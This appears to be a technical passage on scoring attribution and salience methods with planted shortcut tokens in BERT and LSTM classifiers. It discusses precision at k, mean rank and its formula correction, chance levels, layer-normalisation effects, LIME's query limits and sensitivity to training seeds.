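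Ordinary words can still be split into pieces, and the researcher may want to combine the pieces' scores into one score per word. *Learning to Explain* (2026) gives each word the highest score among its pieces. Summing the scores instead can change the ranking. If the pieces "charm" and "ing" score 0.3 each and "zeroa" scores 0.5, "zeroa" ranks first under the maximum, but "charming" ranks first under the sum, with 0.6. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) found the same overall trend with sums and maximums, though it combined tokens into whole examples in a prompt rather than into words. Combining pieces also shortens the ranking, which raises the chance level.

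BERT also adds a marker at the start and end of each input. If the researcher ranks these markers too, the seven-token sentence has nine tokens and the chance level falls from 2/7 to 2/9. A marker can also displace a planted token from the top k. Bastings and colleagues never mask the markers in LIME. For integrated gradients with a mask-token or unknown-word baseline, they give the markers the same embeddings in the baseline as in the input, so the difference $x_i - b_i$ is zero and each marker scores zero. In a signed ranking, the markers still rank above every token with a negative score. The plain gradient and gradient times input can give a marker a high score, so a marker can rank first unless the researcher removes it.

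Generative language models raise the same problem on a larger scale, because their input includes the words they have already generated. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied integrated gradients to a model answering questions. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the total importance and the question received 25%. Nguyen argues that researchers should state which tokens are eligible for a score, since a ranking that includes the model's own words measures something different from one that covers only the prompt.

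## Mean rank

Mean rank is how far down a salience ranking one must read, on average, to find every planted token. Lower is better. Unlike precision at k, it depends on how far below the cut-off a planted token falls.

### The definition and a slip in the formula

For one input, the rank is the smallest r at which the top r tokens include all the planted ones. This is the position of the lowest-placed planted token. Averaging over the synthetic test set gives

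$$rank(s) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \min\{\, r : gt_k(x) \subseteq top_r(s, m, x) \,\}$$

Bastings and colleagues describe the score this way in words, but the formula in their preprint does not match:

$$rank(s) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \arg\min_r |\,top_r(s, m, x) \setminus gt_k(x)\,|$$

The backslash means set subtraction, so this formula counts the tokens in the top r that are not planted. That count never falls as r grows, so it is always lowest at r = 1, and every salience method would get a mean rank of 1. Subtracting in the other order, $gt_k(x) \setminus top_r(s, m, x)$, gives the planted tokens that are not yet in the top r. Their number falls to zero and stays there, so the rank is the smallest r at which it is zero.

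The table applies both versions to ranking B from the seven-token example, which begins "onea, charming, zeroa, fun".

| r | Token added | Unplanted tokens in the top r (preprint) | Planted tokens still to be found (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | onea | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | charming | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | zeroa | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | fun | 2 | 0 |

The preprint's formula gives a rank of 1, and the corrected one gives 3. The error seems to affect only the notation, because the preprint's formula could not produce the published mean ranks, which range from 1 to over 200.

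Rankings A, B and C have ranks of 2, 3 and 4. Suppose ranking D is the same as B except that "zeroa" comes last. D's precision is still 0.5, but its rank is 7.

The same score, under the name coverage error, is used to measure how well a model ranks labels for items that have several. The Python library scikit-learn includes it, and the documentation page *sklearn.metrics.coverage_error* specifies that tied items all get the worst position any of them could have. If LIME gives a weight only to "zeroa" and leaves the other six tokens at zero, "onea" counts as seventh. Breaking the tie at random would put it at 4.5 on average.

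### The best possible value and the chance level

The best possible mean rank is k, because k tokens cannot fit into fewer than k places. The worst is n, the length of the input.

A random ranking has an expected rank of

$$\frac{k(n+1)}{k+1}$$

The k planted tokens divide the n − k ordinary tokens in the ranking into k + 1 groups: those above the first planted token, those between one planted token and the next, and those below the last. In a random order, each group has the same expected size, (n − k)/(k + 1). The last planted token comes after k of these groups and the other k − 1 planted tokens, so its expected position is k(n − k)/(k + 1) + k, which simplifies to the formula above.

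For the seven-token sentence, the chance level for the rank is 2 × 8/3, or about 5.3. Ranking C puts both planted tokens just below the cut-off, so its precision is 0, which is worse than the chance level of 0.29, but its rank of 4 is better than chance.

The published random baselines for Toxicity match the formula. The one-token baseline of 27 implies an average length of about 53 tokens. For that length, the formula gives 2 × 54/3 = 36 for two planted tokens, which is the published figure for both two-token shortcuts. Using the average length is valid because the formula is linear in n, unlike the chance level of precision, k/n.

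The formula also works for IMDB, where a one-token baseline of 120 predicts 160 for two tokens and the published values are 161 and 162. It fits SST2 less well, where a one-token baseline of 11 predicts about 15 but the published values are 16 and 17. Rounding explains part of that gap, and so does the extra planted token, which slightly lengthens the two-token inputs.

### Comparing different inputs

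A mean rank is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the inputs. With one planted token, a random ordering scores 11 on SST2 and 120 on IMDB. The documentation for *ArithmeticMeanRank* in PyKEEN, a software library for models that predict missing facts in databases, contains a similar warning that the score depends on the number of candidates. The size of the shortcut matters too. A mean rank of 2 is perfect for a two-token shortcut, but the best possible value for a single token is 1.

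One remedy is to rescale each input's rank $r$ so that 0 is perfect and 1 is the chance level:

$$\frac{r - k}{k(n-k)/(k+1)}$$

The denominator is the chance level minus k. Rankings A to D score 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.5 on this scale. For the LSTM on the ordered-pair shortcut, gradient times input has a mean rank of 3 on SST2 and 24 on IMDB. Rescaling those averages with the published random baselines gives about 0.07 and 0.14, so the method is close to perfect on both datasets, even though its raw mean rank is eight times higher on IMDB. Rescaling each input before averaging would be more accurate, but that requires the individual ranks.

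A few bad inputs can also dominate the mean. Suppose every text has 200 tokens, one of them planted, and a method ranks the planted token first in 95 texts and last in 5. The mean rank is (95 × 1 + 5 × 200)/100, or about 11, although the token's rank is always either 1 or 200.

One version of LIME replaced hidden words with the mask token. For BERT on IMDB with a single planted token, this version had a precision of 0.93 and a mean rank of 13. It ranked the token first in 93% of inputs, so the token's average rank in the other 7% must have been (13 − 0.93)/0.07, or about 172.

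The median rank in that case is 1, because more than half of the ranks are 1. It describes the typical input better than the mean does, but it would still be 1 if the method had failed on 40% of inputs. A median is most useful alongside the mean or the share of inputs whose rank is above some limit. Rescaling also limits how much one failure can raise the mean, since no input can score more than 2 with one planted token or 1.5 with two. A failure on a long text then counts no more than a failure on a short one.

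### Reading precision and mean rank together

Bastings and colleagues report both scores because the two give complementary information. The table shows LSTM results where the two scores seem to disagree. The last column gives the published averages after the rescaling above.

| Method | Test set | Precision (chance) | Mean rank (chance) | Rescaled rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | Toxicity, single token | 0.37 (0.03) | 2 (27) | 0.04 |
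| Gradient, L2 norm | Toxicity, ordered pair | 0.56 (0.06) | 13 (36) | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | Toxicity, ordered pair | 0.60 (0.06) | 21 (36) | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | IMDB, token in context | 0.35 (0.01) | 212 (161) | 1.32 |

Precision at 1 gives no credit when the planted token ranks second or lower, so the L2 norm scores only 0.37 on the single-token shortcut. In the 63% of inputs where the token was not first, its average position was (2 − 0.37)/0.63, or about 2.6. Even if the published mean rank of 2 was rounded down from just under 2.5, that average is at most 3.4. A developer who read the top five tokens would therefore usually see the shortcut.

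On the ordered pair, the mean of the gradient has slightly higher precision than the L2 norm, but a much worse mean rank. To find both planted tokens, a developer would have to read 21 tokens on average with the mean and 13 with the L2 norm. Bastings and colleagues interpret a worse rank at similar precision as a sign that the method consistently ranks one planted token at the top and the other far down.

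The two scores do not prove that this is what happened. If a method finds the whole shortcut in a share $a$ of the inputs, the rank there is exactly k, so the average rank in the remaining inputs is

$$\frac{rank(s) - k\,a}{1 - a}$$

For the mean of the gradient, a precision of 0.60 is consistent with any $a$ from 0.2 to 0.6. If $a$ is 0.2, the method finds exactly one token in every remaining input, and the other token ranks about 26th on average. If $a$ is 0.6, it finds neither token in the remaining inputs, and the lower one ranks about 50th on average. Toxicity inputs average only 53 tokens, so in the second case the lower token would have to rank nearly last almost every time, or the failures would have to occur mostly on long comments. Bastings and colleagues' interpretation is therefore more plausible, though reporting $a$ would confirm or refute it.

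### Why a method can rank worse than chance

On IMDB, gradient times input has a precision of 0.35, which is far above chance, but a mean rank of 212, which is worse than the random baseline of 161. The precision means that at least one planted token was in the top two in 35% to 70% of inputs. The length of the reviews cannot explain the poor mean rank, because the random baseline comes from reviews of the same length.

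The mean rank of 212 may arise because the method finds one planted token and treats the other as irrelevant. If both tokens landed at random, the mean rank would be 161, which implies that these inputs average about 240 tokens. If one planted token were always first and the other landed anywhere else at random, the mean rank would be about (2 + 240)/2 = 121. To reach 212, the method must regularly rank at least one planted token towards the bottom.

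A negative score would put a token near the bottom, because Bastings and colleagues rank tokens by signed score. An irrelevant token should score near zero and so rank around the middle. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, observe that the scores of unimportant tokens centre on zero for the three methods they tested, including integrated gradients and LIME. A token with a score of zero would rank 212th out of 240 only if nearly nine tenths of the other tokens had positive scores.

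The same pattern appears in the invented scores from the discussion of signed values, where "zeroa" scored 0.9 and "onea" scored −0.7, the lowest score in the sentence. The rank is therefore 2 by absolute value but 7 by signed value, which is worse than the chance level of 5.3.

The L2 norm of the gradient, which cannot be negative, provides some evidence that the missing token had a large negative score under gradient times input. For the same LSTM and test set, the L2 norm had a precision of 0.50 and a mean rank of 22, so the model's output was quite sensitive to both planted tokens. This evidence is not conclusive, because a token can have a large gradient and still get a small score when the gradient is multiplied by the embedding. Sorting the gradient-times-input scores by absolute value would test the explanation directly. If it is right, the mean rank should fall far below 161.

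A negative score does not necessarily mean that the token counts against the prediction. Under the token-in-context rule, the label depends on both planted tokens, and removing either one leaves the model with only the review's ordinary words to go on. The score may be negative because the gradient was measured at a point where the output has levelled off and small changes are a poor guide to the token's overall effect. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a whole path, did better on this test set. With an all-zero baseline, its precision was 0.67 and its mean rank was 118.

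### Alternatives to the two scores

Other scores could be computed from the same rankings. Reciprocal rank, which is common in search evaluation, is 1 divided by the position of the first planted token. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the positions of the planted tokens. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen planted token ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary one.

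| Ranking | Precision at 2 | Rank | Reciprocal rank | Average precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.5 | 7 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.5 |

A, B and D have the same reciprocal rank, because the measure ignores every planted token after the first. This problem disappears with a single planted token, and reciprocal rank then equals average precision, as TREC's *Known Item Search Evaluation* notes. That document, from a long-running series of search-engine evaluations in the United States, recommends the reciprocal because it bounds the score and emphasises the differences that matter. Falling from first place to second lowers the score by 0.5, while falling from 100th to 200th lowers it by only 0.005, so a few very poor ranks cannot dominate the average. But *Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation* (2023)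 points out that reciprocal rank takes few distinct values, so strong systems often tie. Ties would also be a problem for single-token shortcuts, where many salience methods rank the planted token first almost every time.

AUROC has a chance level of 0.5 whatever the length of the input or the shortcut. With one planted token it equals (n − r)/(n − 1), so it is another way of rescaling the rank. It can look too high on long texts. A planted token in 12th place out of 240 gives an AUROC of 0.95, but a developer who read only the top ten tokens would miss it.

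A researcher could also use the sizes of the scores instead of their order, by measuring the share of total salience that falls on the planted tokens. In the invented example, the absolute scores add up to 2.47, and the planted tokens account for 1.6 of that, or 65%. Counting only positive scores gives 84%, all of it from "zeroa". Adding the signed scores gives a total of −0.33 and a meaningless share of −61%. The share also falls as texts get longer. If the planted token scores 1 and each of 239 other tokens scores 0.01, the ranking is perfect but the planted token accounts for only 30% of the total. The share also depends on the scale of the scores, which differs between salience methods. Squaring all of a method's positive scores, for example, would raise the share on its top tokens without changing the ranking.

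Every ranking has a top token, even for a text with no shortcut, and none of these scores measures whether that token is a shortcut. To address this, Eshuijs and colleagues compared the salience scores of planted names with those of random names put into the same reviews. In this comparison, an AUROC of 1 means that a single threshold could separate every shortcut from every harmless name.

They also used Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two groups' mean scores divided by their pooled standard deviation:

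$$d = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)/2}}$$

AUROC stops rising once the two groups no longer overlap, but d keeps growing as they move apart. Suppose random names have a mean score of 0.2, planted names have a mean of 0.8, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.2. Then d is 3 and, if the scores are normally distributed, AUROC is about 0.98. Raising the planted names' mean to 1.4 doubles d to 6 but raises AUROC by at most about 0.02. The wider gap helps a developer who has to choose the threshold from a small sample, because a slightly misplaced threshold will still separate the two groups.

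## What the scores showed for common salience methods

In the main experiment by Bastings and colleagues, one of the simplest methods, the L2 norm of the gradient, came close to a perfect score on BERT and did poorly on the LSTM. Gradient times input did the reverse. The researchers tried more than twenty settings from the four families of methods on each model, across the three datasets and three shortcut types. Every score came from one trained model and one run.

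The table shows precision for one setting of each method. Each cell gives the scores for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair, in that order. The last column averages all nine scores.

| Model and method | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient (L2 norm) | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.98 |
| BERT, gradient (mean) | 0.41, 0.44, 0.42 | 0.41, 0.38, 0.41 | 0.41, 0.45, 0.44 | 0.42 |
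| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.43, 0.47 | 0.44 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71, 0.58, 0.71 | 0.99, 0.64, 0.61 | 0.70, 0.50, 0.47 | 0.66 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98, 0.88, 0.77 | 0.99, 0.77, 0.71 | 1.00, 0.59, 0.78 | 0.83 |
| LSTM, gradient (L2 norm) | 0.95, 0.50, 0.51 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.37, 0.54, 0.56 | 0.61 |
| LSTM, gradient (mean) | 0.28, 0.23, 0.28 | 0.25, 0.27, 0.20 | 0.59, 0.48, 0.60 | 0.35 |
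| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00, 0.76, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.35, 0.81 | 1.00, 0.68, 0.88 | 0.82 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00, 0.72, 0.83 | 1.00, 0.67, 0.79 | 1.00, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.88 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00, 0.84, 0.85 | 1.00, 0.66, 0.80 | 1.00, 0.85, 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Random ranking | 0.06, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.03, 0.07, 0.06 | 0.05 |

The integrated gradients rows use logits and 1,000 steps, with the mask token as the baseline for BERT and zeros for the LSTM. The LIME rows use 3,000 masked copies and the unknown-word token.

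### Results by model and shortcut

On BERT, the L2 norm's lowest precision was 0.87, for the token-in-context shortcut on IMDB. Its mean rank there still rounded to 2, the best possible value, so a planted token that missed the top two usually ranked just below them. The L1 norm did equally well.

On the LSTM, the L2 norm ranked the single planted token first in nearly every film review but did much worse on Toxicity. Its precision on the two-token shortcuts was always close to 0.5. On SST2, a method that always ranked one planted token first and the other at random would have a mean rank of about 12. The published mean ranks for the L2 norm are 11 and 15, so it probably ranked the second token little better than chance.

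Gradient times input scored perfectly on all three of the LSTM's single-token test sets, but not on shortcuts with two tokens. On IMDB, its precision fell from 1.00 to 0.35 for the token-in-context shortcut. Bastings and colleagues conclude that a test with a single token isn't enough to judge a method. They also write in their blog post that single-token shortcuts are easy for salience methods to find, which is true of most methods on the LSTM but not of gradient times input on BERT.

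The paper reports that performance mostly fell on longer inputs. With the token-in-context shortcut on BERT, for example, LIME scored 0.88 on SST2 and 0.77 on IMDB, which has longer inputs. But with the single-token shortcut on BERT, integrated gradients rose from 0.71 on SST2 to 0.99 on IMDB. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of length.

They recommend the L2 norm over more complex methods only for developers who use BERT and want to know whether a simple combination of tokens could determine the label. The blog post limits this further, to classifiers that take a single text as input. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, a 2022 follow-up, needed a method that reliably finds important tokens and adopted the L2 norm for BERT because of these results. Other researchers had rejected the L2 norm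 because it has no sign.

### How much the settings mattered

On BERT, replacing the norm of the gradient with its mean lowered average precision from 0.98 to 0.42. Bastings and colleagues use this drop to explain why Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2021), who used means, found a single planted token in SST2 only 12% to 13% of the time. The explanation is incomplete, because the mean still scored 0.41 in Bastings and colleagues' own experiment on SST2.

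For BERT, the precision of integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. With logits, it averaged 0.66 with the mask token, 0.44 with zeros and 0.36 with the padding token. The padding baseline scored 0.14 on the ordered-pair shortcut in SST2, barely above the chance level of 0.10. For the LSTM, all three baselines tested averaged between 0.82 and 0.88.

Using probabilities instead of logits lowered the average for BERT with the mask baseline from 0.66 to 0.46. This may be because a confident classifier's probability stays near 0 or 1 along most of the path, so the scores depend on the few steps that fall on the short stretch where it changes. That would fit the one case in which extra steps helped. With probabilities, going from 100 to 1,000 steps raised precision for the token in context from 0.37 to 0.48 on SST2 and from 0.34 to 0.47 on IMDB. With logits, the extra steps made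 almost no difference.

LIME improved with more masked copies, especially on long inputs. On BERT, increasing the number of copies from 100 to 1,000 raised precision for IMDB's ordered pair from 0.44 to 0.70. When LIME used the unknown-word token, a further increase to 3,000 added at most 0.03 on any BERT test set.

LIME's precision also depended on how it hid tokens. With 3,000 copies on BERT, average precision was 0.83 when LIME replaced them with the unknown-word token, 0.78 with the mask token and 0.76 when it deleted them. The difference was largest for the token-in-context shortcut on SST2, where the unknown-word token scored 0.88 and the mask token 0.62. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because BERT's training on the classification task doesn't include the mask token but does include the unknown-word token, which replaces rare words and words hidden at random. On the LSTM,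 deleting tokens worked about as well as replacing them.

### Why the L2 norm worked on BERT

Bastings and colleagues suggest that gradients are less noisy in BERT because it has residual connections. These add a layer's input to its output, which gives the gradient a route around the layer. The researchers did not test this explanation, and BERT also differs from their LSTM in other ways. It has twelve layers instead of one, about twenty times as many parameters, and much more extensive pretraining.

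Residual connections also cannot explain why the mean did so badly, since the mean and the L2 norm are computed from the same gradient. And in BERT, the gradient does not pass around a layer entirely unchanged. BERT is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and it applies layer normalisation after each residual addition. *KiteNorm* (2026) shows that in this design the normalisation's derivative multiplies the gradient on both the route through the layer and the route around it.

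Layer normalisation may itself explain much of the pattern. It takes a token's vector, subtracts the mean of the entries, and divides by their standard deviation:

$$LN(x)_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

The constant ε is tiny and prevents division by zero. Adding the same number to every entry of $x$ leaves the output unchanged. So does multiplying every entry by the same positive number, if ε is negligible. The gradient therefore has no component in either of these directions. *Observable Propagation* (2023) gives a formula that makes this visible. Leaving out the learned scaling, the gradient is

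$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\lVert Px\rVert}\,P\left(I-\frac{(Px)(Px)^{\top}}{\lVert Px\rVert^{2}}\right)n$$

Here $n$ is the gradient arriving from the rest of the network, and $P$ subtracts a vector's mean from each of its entries. The bracket removes the part of $n$ along the centred input $Px$, and the outer $P$ removes the mean.

If a token has the embedding (3, 0, 0), its gradient must be a multiple of (0, 1, −1). The L2 norm of that gradient depends on how sensitive the model's output is to the token. But the mean of the gradient's entries is always 0, and so is the gradient-times-input score, which is the gradient's dot product with (3, 0, 0).

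BERT normalises each token's embedding before the first layer. If Bastings and colleagues took their gradients before that step, the mean and gradient times input had almost nothing left to measure, while the L2 norm was largely unaffected. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, call this loss "relevance collapse". They show that layer normalisation multiplies the total gradient-times-input score by

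$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}$$

With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 of the score remains. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves that the score goes to zero as ε does.

The published scores for the mean are consistent with a true mean of zero, in which case rounding errors would determine the ranking. Those errors tend to be largest for tokens with large gradients, and their sign is close to random, so a planted token would rank near the top in about half of the inputs and near the bottom in the rest. On IMDB, the mean ranked BERT's single planted token first in 41% of inputs, with a mean rank of 132. With two planted tokens, at least one would be near the bottom about three quarters of the time, so the mean rank should be about one and a half times as high, or 198. The published values are 203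 and 206. Switching from logits to probabilities also changed the mean's scores on BERT slightly, although it should not affect the ranking in exact arithmetic.

Layer normalisation could also explain why integrated gradients with a zero baseline scored the same as gradient times input on BERT. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that the two methods are equivalent with a single step. With more steps, every embedding along the path from zero is a scaled-down copy of the original, and layer normalisation undoes the scaling, so the network gives the same output at every point. The gradient keeps its direction, and its length changes by the same factor for every token. Adding up the steps therefore gives a multiple of the gradient-times-input score, which ranks the tokens in the same order.

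If this argument is right, neither the number of steps nor the choice between logits and probabilities should matter with a zero baseline. On BERT, gradient times input and all four zero-baseline settings have the same precision to two decimal places on all nine test sets. They differ on the LSTM, which has no layer normalisation. A mask-token baseline changes the direction of the embeddings along the path. Normalisation does not undo that change, which may be why the mask-token baseline did better on BERT.

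This explanation of the 2022 results is conjecture. It assumes that the gradients came from before the first normalisation, and that the zero baseline shrank both each embedding and the position information BERT adds to it. Gradient times input also doesn't always perform poorly on transformers. Ali and colleagues started from a text of unknown-word tokens, restored the original tokens in order of importance, and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. Gradient times input scored 0.847 on SST2 and 0.920 on IMDB, compared with 0.664 and 0.673 for a random order. They calculated token importance from the first-layer vectors, after position information had been added. If those vectors had already been normalised, the first and most direct collapse would not apply.

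Ali and colleagues propose treating the denominator of layer normalisation as a constant when computing the gradient. This change alone raised the score of gradient times input to 0.907 on SST2 and 0.935 on IMDB. Making the same change in a planted-shortcut test would test the explanation. It should improve gradient times input but not the mean of the gradient, because the mean entry would still be subtracted. The improvement might be modest, because when Mehri and colleagues applied a similar correction, along with changes to other parts of an image transformer, gradient times input's average score on a deletion test over four datasets rose only from 37.0 to 38.1.

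The formula also gives a reason to doubt the L2 norm's success. The gradient's length is inversely proportional to the length of the centred embedding, $\lVert Px\rVert$. The planted tokens were new to BERT, so their embeddings did not come from its original training. If these embeddings were shorter than those of ordinary words, the planted tokens would have had larger gradients for that reason alone. One could check this by adding another new token with no connection to the label and seeing where the L2 norm ranks it.

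### Limits of methods that mask tokens

LIME avoids gradients, but it has to infer every token's importance from a limited number of masked copies. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat this as a problem of communication over a noisy channel. Each masked copy is a query, and the model's output carries a limited amount of information about which features matter. If $k$ of $d$ features matter, every possible set of $k$ is equally likely, and one query can convey at most $C$ bits, then reliably identifying the set requires more than

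$$T > \frac{1}{C}\log_2\binom{d}{k}$$

queries. No method of analysing the outputs can avoid this limit.

A 20-token text has 190 possible pairs of tokens, so identifying one takes 7.6 bits. A 240-token review has 28,680 pairs, which takes 14.8 bits. If each masked copy is equally informative, the minimum number of copies is about twice as high for the review. But even if each copy supplied only a fifth of a bit, 100 copies would be enough for the review, so this minimum alone probably does not explain LIME's errors on IMDB.

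Practical methods need more queries than the theoretical minimum. Karakaya and Ercetin simulated a model with 12 features, two of which mattered. An exhaustive search over all pairs began to succeed close to that minimum. Lasso, a regression that favours sparse answers and is similar to the one in LIME, needed more queries, and ordinary least squares needed even more. In another simulation, they divided a photograph into segments and allowed 300 queries. The recovered explanation got worse once the number of segments passed about half the number of queries, and collapsed as the number of segments reached the number of queries.

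With 100 masked copies, a 240-token review has more than twice as many tokens as copies; with 1,000, it has about a quarter as many. This fits LIME's results on BERT with the unknown-word token, where increasing the copies from 100 to 1,000 raised average precision by 0.07 on SST2 but by 0.16 on IMDB. However, LIME found a single planted token in 91% of IMDB reviews with only 100 copies. One very influential token can stand out even when the other weights are badly estimated.

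Extra copies may not help with two-token shortcuts if the problem is LIME's linear model. In a linear model, each token adds a fixed amount to the output, but the effect of "zeroa" in a two-token shortcut depends on whether the other planted token is present. Karakaya and Ercetin treat such departures from linearity as interference and find that they can cause persistent errors. This could be why LIME's precision for the token in context was still 0.59 for BERT on Toxicity with 3,000 copies. Their simulations did not include text classifiers, so this explanation is untested.

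### A replication with four tokens

Hu and colleagues reused the protocol in 2023 to test their classifier that labels phrases. They planted "#0#1#2#3" for label 1 and "#4#5#6#7" for label 0, always as four adjacent tokens. They used the datasets SST2 and CoLA, whose sentences are labelled as grammatical or not. As in the original experiment, the synthetic examples made the data 20% larger. The model trained on the mixed data reached 100% accuracy on the synthetic test set, and the control model got about 50%.

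For comparison, they applied integrated gradients to BERT, using a mask-token baseline and 200 steps. The table shows precision at 4 after different amounts of training. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and "top-down" is a version of their classifier that lets a phrase's label depend on the text around it.

| Epochs | Phrase classifier, SST2 | Top-down version, SST2 | Integrated gradients, SST2 | Integrated gradients, CoLA |
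|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 97% | 73% | 100% |
| 3 | 95% | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| 5 | 93% | 77% | 69% | 90% |
| 7 | 93% | 93% | 57% | 86% |
| 9 | 87% | 81% | 66% | 86% |

The scores for integrated gradients on SST2 are close to the 0.58 to 0.71 that Bastings and colleagues reported with the same type of baseline. They also vary by 16 percentage points depending on when training stops. The top-down version fell from 99% to 77% between the third epoch and the fifth, then rose to 93%. Hu and colleagues think precision tends to decline because a model learns the shortcut first and the ordinary meaning of the text later.

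The comparison favours their classifier in one respect, because its branch-by-branch ranking suits a shortcut whose tokens are adjacent. They also describe no examples containing only part of the shortcut, so BERT may have relied on fewer than four tokens, in which case a faithful method would have scored lower. They did not test the L2 norm, so the replication does not test the recommendation for BERT.

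### What one run can support

Models with near-perfect accuracy on the synthetic test set can still have different gradients. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that two classifiers can give every input the same label and still have arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. Retraining the same model with a different random seed, which changes things like the order of the examples, might therefore change the salience scores.

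It is uncertain how much a model's initial values affect its salience scores. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) found that token rankings differed between text classifiers that had different initial values but made almost identical predictions. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) found that gradient-based rankings were less consistent across ten BERT models than those of ALTI, a method that tracks how information from different tokens mixes inside the network. But *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) found that retraining BERT from different initial values had only a limited effect on salience scores, with larger changes for long sentences than short ones.

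The closest evidence for single-token shortcuts comes from Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*. They trained RoBERTa on ten-word sentences in which only a name, "John" or "James", determined the label. Across 100 models that differed only in their random seeds, the explanations were almost identical and gave high scores only to the name. When they replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, the correlation between explanations for that class fell to about 0.7. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network's layers, so their result may not hold for the methods in the 2022 experiment.

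Some methods also tend to rank certain tokens higher regardless of what the model has learned. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and a newer relative, ModernBERT, on sequences of common tokens with random labels. No token could help predict the label, yet the top-ranked tokens still clustered at certain positions and on certain words. The pattern varied with the method, the model and the seed. Inserting the planted tokens at random positions protects the planted-shortcut test against position bias, but not against bias for or against those tokens, because the same few are used throughout the test.

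Each of the nine test sets has its own trained model, so the main result on BERT is stronger evidence than a single run would be. The L2 norm beat gradient times input on all nine, by between 0.40 and 0.70. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, one or the other would win all nine about once in 256 experiments. The comparisons are not fully independent, since all nine models started from the same pre-trained BERT, but random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain gaps this large and consistent.

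Smaller differences need more runs to verify. On the LSTM, integrated gradients averaged 0.88, LIME 0.85 and gradient times input 0.82, but the order changed from one test set to the next, and a new seed could easily reverse it. A new seed could also change individual values, such as the L2 norm's 0.87 for the token in context on IMDB. Repeating the experiment with five seeds would take about a week of computing and would show which differences are stable.

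## Does the model really rely on the planted tokens?

When a salience method ranks a planted token low, precision at k and mean rank both count that as the method's error. This is fair only if the model relied on the token. Bastings and colleagues argue that it must have, because the model trained on the mixed data is almost always right on the synthetic test set, while the control model is right only half the time. Their argument needs three things to be true:

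1. Only the planted tokens predict the label.
2. The model uses every planted token in the input.
3. Each planted token affects the prediction more than any ordinary word does.

### Could anything else predict the label?

The labels of the synthetic examples are random, so the ordinary words should not help to predict them. The control model's score of 50% is consistent with this, but that model was not trained on synthetic examples. If the program that inserts the tokens also deleted the final full stop from every text with label 0, the model trained on the mixed data could learn to predict the label from the full stop. The control model would still score 50%, because full stops don't indicate sentiment.

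A stricter control would be a model trained on the synthetic examples with the planted tokens deleted. If it also scored 50%, no side effect of the insertion could explain the other model's accuracy. The published results show no sign of such a fault, but anyone writing new insertion code would benefit from the extra control.

### Does the model use both tokens of a pair?

In the single-token type, the planted token is the only useful cue in the input, so near-perfect accuracy shows that the model uses it. Accuracy is harder to interpret when the shortcut has two tokens.

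For the ordered pair, the model has to recognise both words. Every synthetic input contains "zeroa" and "onea", and only their order determines the label. A model that recognised only "zeroa" could do no better than guess that "zeroa" comes first when it is in the first half of the text. With random positions in a short text, that guess would be right about 75% of the time, whereas the trained models scored over 99%.

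But a model can recognise both words and still use only the first one in any given input, because, as Bastings and colleagues note, that word determines the label. Such a model would still be right every time. In "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie", it would use "zeroa" and ignore "onea".

The token-in-context type has a wider gap. "Contoken" is in every input of the synthetic test set, so it doesn't help distinguish the labels. A model that always predicted label 0 when "zeroa" appeared, regardless of "contoken", would score 100%. A faithful method would then rank "zeroa" first but wouldn't systematically rank "contoken" above the other words. Its precision would be about 0.5, and the test would rate it as poor.

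The partial-shortcut examples in the training data discourage both simpler rules, but how strongly depends on how many there are, which Bastings and colleagues do not report. They also do not report accuracy on partial-shortcut examples, and neither of their two checks would reveal a model that follows only one token. The table shows roughly what each kind of model would score, using BERT's accuracy on SST2 as an example.

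| Model | Original test set | Synthetic test set | "Zeroa" or "onea" alone, original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both planted tokens | 92.5% | 100% | 92.5% |
| Follows one planted token | 92.5% | 100% | 50% |

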